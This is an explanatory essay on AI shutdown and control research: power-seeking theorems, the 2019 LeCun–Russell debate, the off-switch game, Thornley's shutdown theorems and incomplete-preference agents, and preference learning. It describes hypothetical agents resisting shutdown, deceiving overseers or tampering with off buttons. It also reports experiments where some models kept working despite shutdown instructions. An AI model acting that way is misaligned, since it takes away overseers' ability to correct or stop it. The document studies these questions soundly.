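Alexander Turner and four colleagues proved a much more general result by a similar method in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), published in its final form in 2021. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among states and collects a reward in each. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy earns at least as much reward as any other. They kept the environment fixed and studied how the optimal policy changes when the rewards are rearranged among the states. They proved that if the options available after one action include a copy of all the options available after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second.

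They defined the power of a state as how well an agent starting there can achieve its goal, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever can expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. They also showed that when an agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time, most ways of assigning rewards to states make it optimal to avoid a state it can never leave, as long as there are several others it could settle in. Shutdown is usually such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favor staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

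"Most" here means most rearrangements, counted equally. Developers do not choose goals by rearranging rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem also assumes an agent with an optimal policy in a finite environment it can fully observe, whereas trained systems rarely behave optimally in complicated environments. The proof is about keeping options open and does not show that agents would harm people. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

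Later work tried to extend the result to trained systems. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the theory to learned policies. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar argued formally in 2023 that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned one of the many goals compatible with its training. The hospital's assistant might therefore behave well throughout training and still resist being switched off later.

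Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, and does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If we give the cleaning robot ten different dreams, it faces 13 outcomes, and entering Dreamland is best in ten cases out of 13. If this result reliably predicts what an AI would do, giving a dangerous AI many such dreams is an easy way to make it harmless. If instead a clever AI would see that all the dreams amount to being off, we can infer little about what it will choose from the number of states.

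The objection weakens any attempt to estimate the probability of disaster from the theorem. It doesn't affect the chess robot's reason for staying on, because that reason doesn't depend on counting. But to say how often such reasons will matter, we need to know which goals a real system is likely to have.

Thorstad also questions whether an agent that finds power useful would seize it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may reject a very useful way of achieving some of them because it would interfere with the others. Even a perfectly consistent agent may do this if its preferences include other people's welfare. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it is consistent and values only chess.

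### The case against projecting human motives

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled that some audience members reacted to his argument by standing up, red in the face, and screaming. He had expected them to agree that there was a problem and start working on safe designs.

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that the goal is separate from the intelligence. He attributed the motives of despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in humans. He found it telling that few people who predict disaster imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire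 to dominate anybody.

Pinker also expected engineers to build safeguards into AI with the same common sense they apply to table saws and cars. He thought AI was progressing slowly enough to give them plenty of time to learn from each new version. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, which weakens this part of his case.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in "Don't Fear the Terminator," a 2019 article in *Scientific American*. They compared intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. Natural selection gave animals survival instincts along with intelligence, but AI systems did not evolve, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. As evidence, Zador and LeCun cited female Asian elephants, which live in close cooperative groups without clear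 dominance hierarchies, and orangutans, which mostly live alone. In both species, the males sometimes fight over access to females. Zador and LeCun concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Bostrom would agree with much of this. His orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, and he too had warned against expecting machines to have human passions. The animal evidence supports the claim that intelligence alone doesn't create a wish to dominate. But the chess robot has no such wish either, and neither Pinker's essay nor the *Scientific American* article explains why a machine would let someone stop it from reaching its goal.

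### The exchange over coffee, 2019

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, a reader named Elliot Olds raised this objection, and several prominent researchers joined in. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the thread with light corrections.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, replied with a small mathematical model. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, but a person nearby might switch it off first. The robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell observed that the robot's best policy is to press the button, even if the risk from the person is tiny. It would do this without hatred or a survival instinct, because it needs "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

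Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a probability p that the person switches the robot off before the coffee arrives. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing the button gives a higher expected reward whenever p is above zero.

LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without safeguard terms in its objective. In the model, a safeguard could be a penalty c for harming the person. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − c, so the robot presses it only if p is greater than c. With a penalty of 10, the robot never presses it, because p cannot exceed 1. Russell's calculation still holds for a robot without the penalty.

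Zador objected that killing was a strange solution to single out, because a sufficiently powerful robot could just as well put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. A penalty for harming people would not apply to the force field, so the robot would still collect its full reward. Russell replied that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. The two sides agreed that a designer must add something to the objective, but disagreed about how hard it is to add enough.

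They also debated whether sensible people would give a powerful system a bad objective. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with our values. Russell said people did it all the time, citing social media systems that maximize clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, and LeCun that people notice such errors and fix them. The example supports both claims, but the click-maximizing system could not resist the fix.

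LeCun later proposed some points of agreement, including that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective, so people must be able to update objectives when bad effects appear. He thought this would be much easier with machines than with people, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who was moderating the discussion, worried that a more intelligent system could foil attempts to change its objective. LeCun suggested that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives. Bengio answered that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed one does not work well. Nobody in the thread mentioned Omohundro and Bostrom's reason for expecting resistance, which is that adopting a new goal usually makes the old one less likely to be achieved.

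In other places the participants talked past each other. Russell had said that dangerous behavior could arise without any built-in emotions. LeCun replied as though Russell had claimed that "emotions of survival etc" would inevitably make a machine dangerous. Zador asked whether killing people was a likely or natural solution in the real world, while Russell was defending a calculation about a model he had defined. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner found "confusion" on both sides. He thought they should have debated how probable it is, given their beliefs about a system's likely objectives, that seeking power is optimal or that the system would learn to seek it.

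LeCun also made two points that nobody responded to. One was that the robot's interest in self-preservation would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. Bostrom had considered a similar case in 2012, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them, because each recount slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. So a limited goal may not make an agent stop if continuing has no downside for it.

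The other neglected point, according to LeCun, was that instrumental subgoals influence behavior much less than hardwired objectives do. As evidence, he pointed out that orangutans don't try to dominate. Human behavior also fits his point, since many people save too little for retirement although money would help with almost everything they want. But a consistent maximizer cares about a means in proportion to how much it helps the goal, so a useful subgoal can matter to it as much as any instinct. Whether LeCun was right therefore depends on how closely real systems come to resemble such a maximizer. He noted that the AI systems of 2019 mostly learned a task in advance and then carried it out without regard to the objective, which left them little scope to invent dangerous subgoals. Russell was concerned about what would happen as systems became better at achieving fixed objectives.

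Bengio suspected that much of the disagreement was about risk. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining danger to humanity's survival. LeCun did think a machine's objective would need hardwired and trainable parts that keep its behavior good, and he returned to this idea in a later reply to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

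Language models have made it less likely that a system would take an instruction as literally as the coffee robot does. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which shows that it could recognize limits its instructions left out. The exchange is weaker evidence of how a model would act if it came up with the harmful plan itself, since a system can describe the right conduct without following it.

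### Wild evolution or domestication

Pinker, Zador and LeCun's argument depends on the assumption that AI systems do not evolve. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that they already do. Maarten Boudry, who writes on biological and cultural evolution, and the philosopher Simon Friederich answered him in a journal article. Boudry summarizes the article in *The Selfish Machine* (2025).

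Hendrycks relied on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more descendants. AI models vary, new versions resemble earlier ones, and companies drop the models that lose in the market. Hendrycks expected companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions to whichever systems best helped them beat their rivals. He thought those systems would tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morality.

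Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but deny that selection always favors selfishness. Dogs meet the conditions too, but breeders decide which dogs reproduce and have mostly chosen friendly ones, so a dog that bites people is unlikely to be bred. In Boudry's view, selection tends to produce selfish creatures only when it is blind. AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which models to develop and release, and they generally want models that are helpful and harmless.

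Competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers insist on it. Even a hostile government that wants killer robots has no use for robots that turn on their makers. Boudry does agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could become dangerous if they had to fight one another to survive and reproduce. The collaboration left Boudry more worried about evolutionary scenarios and Friederich less worried, though Friederich still fears other kinds of AI disaster.

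The comparison with breeding also gives cause for concern. Boudry quotes Darwin's remark that people can select only "external and visible characters", while nature acts on every internal organ. Passengers can see that an airline's planes crash, but developers and customers can reward a model only for the good behavior they observe, which selects only for behaving well under observation. Domestication also doesn't remove the chess robot's reason for staying on. A machine bred to be the best possible chess player might have no selfish instincts and still have every reason to keep playing.

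Domesticated animals also keep some of their wild traits. Boudry notes that cattle and pigs still fight for their lives at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. He suspects that comparing AI to domesticated animals exaggerates the danger, because AI has no wild ancestors. But language models do inherit something from the human writing they learn from. Yudkowsky touched on this possibility in a 2001 footnote, where he imagined a fairly stupid AI that is punched and searches its memories of human literature for the right response. He wrote that it might hit back, but it might just as well start choking the person, or cry and complain that it was no longer loved.

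## Consistent choice and human correction, 2014 to 2025

Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot both resist being switched off, and both pursue one narrow goal with perfectly consistent choices. Researchers have since used decision theory to work out how much of the resistance comes from the consistency and how much from the goal. Some have tried to design a consistent agent that accepts correction, while others have proposed giving up some of the consistency.

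### Four axioms and a money pump

The standard account of consistent choice comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 set out four conditions, or axioms, for preferences among risky options, summarized in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Completeness means that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, it also prefers tea to juice. Continuity means that its preferences change smoothly with the probabilities, so it will accept a small enough risk of something terrible in return for a likely improvement. Independence means that if it prefers tea to coffee, it also prefers a coin flip between tea and cake to a coin flip between coffee and cake.

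Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, whether or not it ever does the calculation.

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that breaks them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays 1 for each swap to an option it prefers. After three trades, it has what it started with and is 3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so a trader can repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

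A similar argument applies to beliefs. An agent that thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of dry weather will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way.

Omohundro, Yudkowsky and others used such "coherence arguments" to predict that advanced AI systems would act like maximizers of expected utility. If they were right, alignment researchers cannot choose what kind of agent to align and can at most give a maximizer the right utility function.

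### What consistency makes easier

If an agent satisfies the axioms, one utility function settles all its choices, so designers have a single objective to write and, if something goes wrong, to fix. But people may not be able to put their values in that form. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say that either option is better, or that they are equally good. A utility function gives each option a number, so it always ranks one above the other or ranks them equally.

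Reward functions are often even more limited because they usually add up a separate score for each moment. This makes it hard to reward keeping a promise, since whether an action keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. An agent could follow such an objective exactly and still neglect much of what people care about.

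Consistent agents should also respond predictably to incentives. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggests that people could pledge to stop trading with any agent they catch resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent values resisting at 10 and its trade with people at 30, and expects a 50% chance of being caught. Resisting is then worth 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, so the agent complies. A proud or frightened person might resist anyway. But the agent would resist if it put the chance of being caught below a third, so the pledge depends on people's ability to detect resistance.

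Mathematicians can prove more about rational agents than about confused ones, but some of the results are discouraging. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) models a person and a robot that start with different beliefs about a task and exchange messages until they roughly agree on how good the outcome will be. Both are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. They will very probably reach agreement, but the number of messages in Nayebi's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task. A task described by 50 yes-or-no facts has about a quadrillion states. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages may need exponentially longer.

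In this model, rational agents are therefore easier to align than limited ones, but still impractically hard to align on large tasks. Nayebi contrasts this with an earlier result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which two rational agents who start from the same beliefs need a number of messages that does not depend on the number of states. A rational machine that shared people's background assumptions would be much easier to align than an equally rational one that did not.

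The main argument against consistent agents is that they act on any error in their objective as fully as they can. Suppose the hospital's assistant can choose among 1,000 ways to shorten the waiting list. The managers' scoring rule rates 999 of them correctly but mistakenly gives the top score to deleting patients from it. A perfect maximizer would delete patients every time, while an assistant that picked a method at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. The managers might tolerate an occasional error if they could be sure of correcting the assistant afterwards.

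### The shutdown problem

In 2015 Nate Soares and three colleagues, including Armstrong and Yudkowsky, tried to define an agent that would let people correct it. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), they required a corrigible agent to tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and not to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures and preserve people's ability to correct it as the system changes.

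Even getting an agent to accept being turned off is difficult. A reward for shutting down would have to equal the score the agent expects from continuing to run. Suppose the hospital's assistant expects to score 100 by running the waiting list for another year. If shutdown earns it 50, it will try to stop the managers from turning it off. If shutdown earns it 150, it has a reason to switch itself off, or to behave so badly that the managers do it. At exactly 100 it has no reason to interfere, but the required reward would change whenever its expected score did.

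Armstrong proposed a correction that keeps the two scores equal by changing with the agent's expectations. Soares and colleagues found that agents of this kind could still be unsafe to shut down. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues wrote in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that this approach at best produces an agent that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason of its own to keep the switch working.

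### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, looked for an agent with a positive reason to leave the switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind and can take it immediately, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the robot's uncertainty as a chance move that sets the action's true value before the game begins, and only the person sees that value.

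Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person never makes a mistake, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is better because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks.

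Now suppose the person errs at rate e, sometimes stopping a good action and sometimes permitting a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Waiting is worth more than 2 only while e is below 0.4. If a person pressed the switch at random, they would err half the time, and waiting would be worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare random switching to a lightning strike, which gives the robot no information about whether its action was good.

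With any probability p of at least one half in place of 0.6, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so waiting is better when e is less than 1 − p. In this example, the robot defers as long as it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot itself. If it becomes 95% confident, it will no longer defer to someone who errs one time in ten.

A robot certain that its action is good gains nothing by deferring to a person, and loses something if the person ever errs. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain will reason the same way about an adult who has noticed something wrong.

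In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people make most of their mistakes when the choice matters little, which gives the robot more reason to defer to them on important decisions.

Designers cannot solve the problem simply by making the robot more uncertain about what the person wants. Greater uncertainty gives it a stronger incentive to wait, but a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants chooses worse actions, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the switch is their robot's only source of information about what the person wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, investigate the person's wishes on its own, and then decide what to do.

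In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person sends a robot a message about what they prefer, and the robot uses it to estimate their utilities. The robot never disables its off-switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, it keeps the switch working only if it remains uncertain about those utilities. The paper therefore warns against building AI systems on machine learning models that don't account for uncertainty.

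The off-switch game shows that a perfectly consistent agent can welcome correction. But the game assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the person and is unsure only of the details. A paperclip maximizer would not have the same reason to accept correction, because its goal doesn't depend on whether people think paperclips are good.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley considers agents whose goals may have nothing to do with what people want. He tries to specify how to design one that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard.

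One theorem shows that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers the opposite will try to cause it to be pressed. Most of the conditions are modest, such as that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. The most contestable is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

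Another theorem shows that agents with complete and transitive preferences will rarely be neutral about the button. Thornley imagines an agent that could live a short or a long life and discover between zero and five facts in either. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, it must prefer a long life with three facts to a short life with three. For each short life, there can therefore be at most one long life that leaves the agent indifferent. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long life, the agent is indifferent about at most six and has a preference in at least 30.

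The remaining theorem concerns patience. A useful fact-finding agent should be willing to give up 50 facts today to find 101 tomorrow. But if it learns that people plan to shut it down tonight, the same patience makes it willing to give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown and find 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent would sacrifice even more to stay on, so the patience that makes an agent useful also makes it harder to shut down.

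Developers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering with the shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that they could rely on the result. An agent penalized for blocking the button might still build a decoy, talk people out of pressing the real one, or get another system to block it. Developers could penalize each trick they thought of, but they could not tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion to tampering or only a list of forbidden tricks.

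Thorstad objects that the theorem about preferences and actions describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down could similarly change an AI's choice. The request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, as the person's decision is in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about respecting people will also see a difference between ignoring a request and never having received one. Thorstad accepts that developers may fail to make an agent that always does what people want, but he thinks an agent that sometimes disobeys is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

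This reply works for an agent that cares at least somewhat about people. A pure paperclip maximizer would learn from the request only that people were about to interfere. The disagreement is therefore partly about how badly training is likely to go wrong.

Thorstad also criticizes Krakovna and Kramar's argument that trained agents will probably avoid shutdown in new situations. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that would have produced the best behavior in training. Thorstad gives the example of an unattended albino snake. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will almost certainly leave it alone. Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an AI with the same experience would be at least as likely to steal the snake as to walk away, because its training never included an albino one. Current models generalize much better than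 that, so the assumption is a poor guide to how they will respond when asked to stop.

Experiments on real models have had mixed results. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, kept answering problems despite the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced that rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

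Researchers at Google DeepMind then made the instructions even clearer. Three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the researchers explained how to comply, and also when the researchers told them they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A strong drive for self-preservation should have made the models resist more after the second explanation. They more likely resisted because they were trying to finish the task and found the instructions unclear. But shutdown in this test only threatened the completion of some math problems, so the result is little evidence of how a model would behave with more at stake.

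### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The theorem about fact-finding depends on the completeness axiom, which Thornley proposes dropping. He would train agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such an agent would choose at random between lives of different lengths.

People have gaps in their preferences too. Thornley gives the example of someone who prefers mint chocolate chip ice cream to plain mint but has no preference between pistachio and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign pistachio the same number as both kinds of mint while assigning mint chocolate chip a higher number than plain mint.

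To see how gaps could help, suppose an agent values only paperclips and learns that people want to shut it down. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but becomes much more likely to run longer.

| Choice | Short life | Long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

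An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 expected paperclips and allowing it yields 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 if its life is short, and 3 instead of 2 if its life is long, so it allows shutdown. It ignores that resisting makes a long life more likely.

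The agent in the example lets people switch it off even though its goal is terrible. This is the proposal's main attraction, because developers would not have to teach the agent human values or everything that counts as resistance. They would only have to train it to choose randomly between lengths, by giving it less reward when it keeps choosing the same length and preventing it from remembering its earlier choices. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in simple grid worlds and came close to the behavior they wanted.

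Thornley's agent need not be shortsighted. Offered $1 now or $3 at the next step, it can choose the $3, because the extra $2 it gains in a long life outweighs the $1 it loses in a short one. He also acknowledges exceptions to his guarantee. A paperclip-making agent might build a factory on top of its off button because that was the most convenient place. Or it might take successful resistance as a sign that it is powerful enough to make ten paperclips later, so resisting looks better in a long life. Thornley expects an agent reasoning like this to put very little effort into resisting, since succeeding with little effort would be even stronger evidence of its power.

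Thorstad thinks the remedy has too great a drawback. Suppose an agent is collecting coins in a game that lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more steps. An ordinary agent presses the button if the extra time lets it collect more coins. Thornley's agent chooses between the short game and the long one at random, however many coins the long game offers. Thorstad compares this agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he would be richer if he hadn't paid, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that paying makes jail less likely.

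Thornley had anticipated a version of this comparison. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail. An agent with no preference between long and short lives isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But its owner may well want the extra coins, and Cullen and colleagues recognize that their measure of usefulness leaves this out. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown dangerously, and Thorstad doubts that they are likely to.

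### Whether advanced agents must be coherent

An agent with gaps in its preferences might not keep them. Suppose it has mint chocolate chip ice cream and someone offers pistachio. It has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It may then trade the pistachio for plain mint, which it likes less than the mint chocolate chip it started with. An agent that foresaw this might fill in its gaps to avoid such trades, which would remove Thornley's safeguard.

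Thornley answers that the agent could make a plan and stick to it. It would be enough for the agent to refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. Sami Petersen defends this answer with formal proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The paper responds to an argument by John Wentworth and David Lorell that gaps in an agent's preferences lead it to adopt strategies that are worse than an available alternative whatever happens.

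Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect a present choice. They would say that if you have no preference between pistachio and plain mint, it shouldn't matter that you once held mint chocolate chip. Thornley replies that an engineer needs to know only whether an agent can stick to a plan, not whether doing so is rational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and denies that rationality requires complete preferences.

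A more practical worry is that an agent that remembers past options to avoid the money pump could gradually lose the gaps in its preferences. Commenters on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* call this "trammelling". The agent might settle at random on a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then try to stop anyone from pressing it, which is the behaviour Thornley wanted to prevent.

Other critics question how much we could learn from coherence even if advanced agents had it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* credits Shah, Bales and others with the observation that almost any behavior maximizes some utility function. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, we can invent a function that gives 1 to that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. We could do the same for a machine that does nothing. So we can't conclude from coherence alone that an agent will seek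 power, nor can we predict what it will do.

Defenders of the coherence arguments can answer that nobody worries about goals like the shopper's. The chess robot aims to win games, and if we know both that goal and that the robot is consistent, we can predict much of what it will do. But this prediction depends on an assumption about what kind of goal the agent has, which isn't part of the axioms.

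Bales also argues that behaving like a maximizer of expected utility can take a lot of resources and bring only limited benefits. Some utility functions are too complicated for any realistic machine to maximize consistently. For example, an agent might prefer road networks that let a salesperson visit every town on a route no longer than a certain distance. Even checking whether a large network qualifies can take an enormous amount of computation. An agent with limited resources may do better with approximations that sometimes violate the axioms.

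Omohundro had expected agents to remove their inconsistencies because someone might exploit them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites an argument that competition could instead protect inconsistent agents by driving out the traders who run money pumps on them. How consistent real AI systems become is partly an empirical question, and researchers have since begun to measure it in language models.

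If advanced agents need not be coherent across everything they do, designers can choose how coherent to make them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends tool-like AI systems, with consistent preferences within each task but none that extend across tasks. An assistant that scores its work on each instruction and tries to maximize the total has an incentive to talk users into giving it easier instructions. An assistant with no preference between one set of instructions and another would lack that incentive, for the same reason that Thornley's agent doesn't give anything up to keep running longer.

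Gaps in an AI's preferences might also make it more faithful to the people it serves. If someone has not decided which of two careers would be better, an AI with a complete ranking of careers might steer that person toward the one it ranks higher when it should leave the choice open.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to engineer such gaps at scale, and that uncertainty about the right utility function might make a fully coherent agent safe. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining the two approaches. Non-Archimedean utilities are those in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, so an agent of this kind would give up continuity as well as completeness.

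## Human biases in the data and in the machine, 2018 to 2026

When developers cannot write down an agent's goal, they can have the agent learn it from what people do or which answers people prefer. But people misjudge probabilities, give in to pressure and forget what they meant to do, so their behavior is an unreliable guide to what they want. Even a perfectly consistent, unbiased agent can therefore learn a goal that reflects human biases.

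### Three readings of one behavior

Suppose the hospital's assistant learns what a manager wants by watching her book appointments. Whenever two patients need the same slot, she gives it to the one who complains more loudly. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, usually assumes that people choose well apart from random mistakes. An assistant that made this assumption would conclude that the manager values loud complaints.

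In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a machine could learn without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores the available actions, and a planner, which turns those scores into behavior. The planner contains all the person's reasoning and biases. The machine observes only the behavior, and at least three combinations of reward function and planner always fit it.

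| Reading of the manager | Score for booking the loud patient | Score for booking the quiet patient | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest score |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest score |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores and follows a fixed habit |

All three readings predict that the loud patient gets the slot, and they would still agree however long the assistant watched. Even when Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the machine already knew what the person would do in every situation, it could not choose between the readings. The online essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two scientific theories with identical predictions are equally useful for prediction. But the assistant also has to act on what it learns. It will favor loud patients if it thinks the manager is rational and quiet ones if it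 thinks she is anti-rational, and it has no reason to favor either if it thinks she is indifferent.

Scientists often choose the simplest of competing explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the manager's behavior, and the three readings in the table add almost nothing to that. A more sensible explanation is that she wants to treat the sickest patients first but is swayed by loud complaints. This explanation needs a longer program, which must also specify how much the complaints sway her and when. Occam's razor therefore favors the three readings in the table, even though most people would reject them.

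The sensible explanation also has an opposite, in which the manager wants the sickest patients treated last but is nearly always wrong about how to achieve this. Reversing both the scores and the planner takes only a few extra characters of code, so we cannot rule this explanation out on grounds of simplicity either.

The proof covers any reasonable programming language, though someone could rig a language to make the sensible explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, and support this with evidence that human biases are intricate. One such bias is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number shifts a person's estimate toward it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases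 would have to include details like these.

To choose between the readings, a machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behavior. For example, it might assume that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry and not enjoying it. Examining the person's internal reasoning could also help. Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet at poker with a hand that almost nothing can beat. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both motives, but we could tell which one she had from her reasoning if we knew how to interpret it.

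People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so they must share many such assumptions. A machine that judged people as they judge one another would start with an advantage, which is a reason to want it to be somewhat humanlike. But the assumptions vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently, and cases in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

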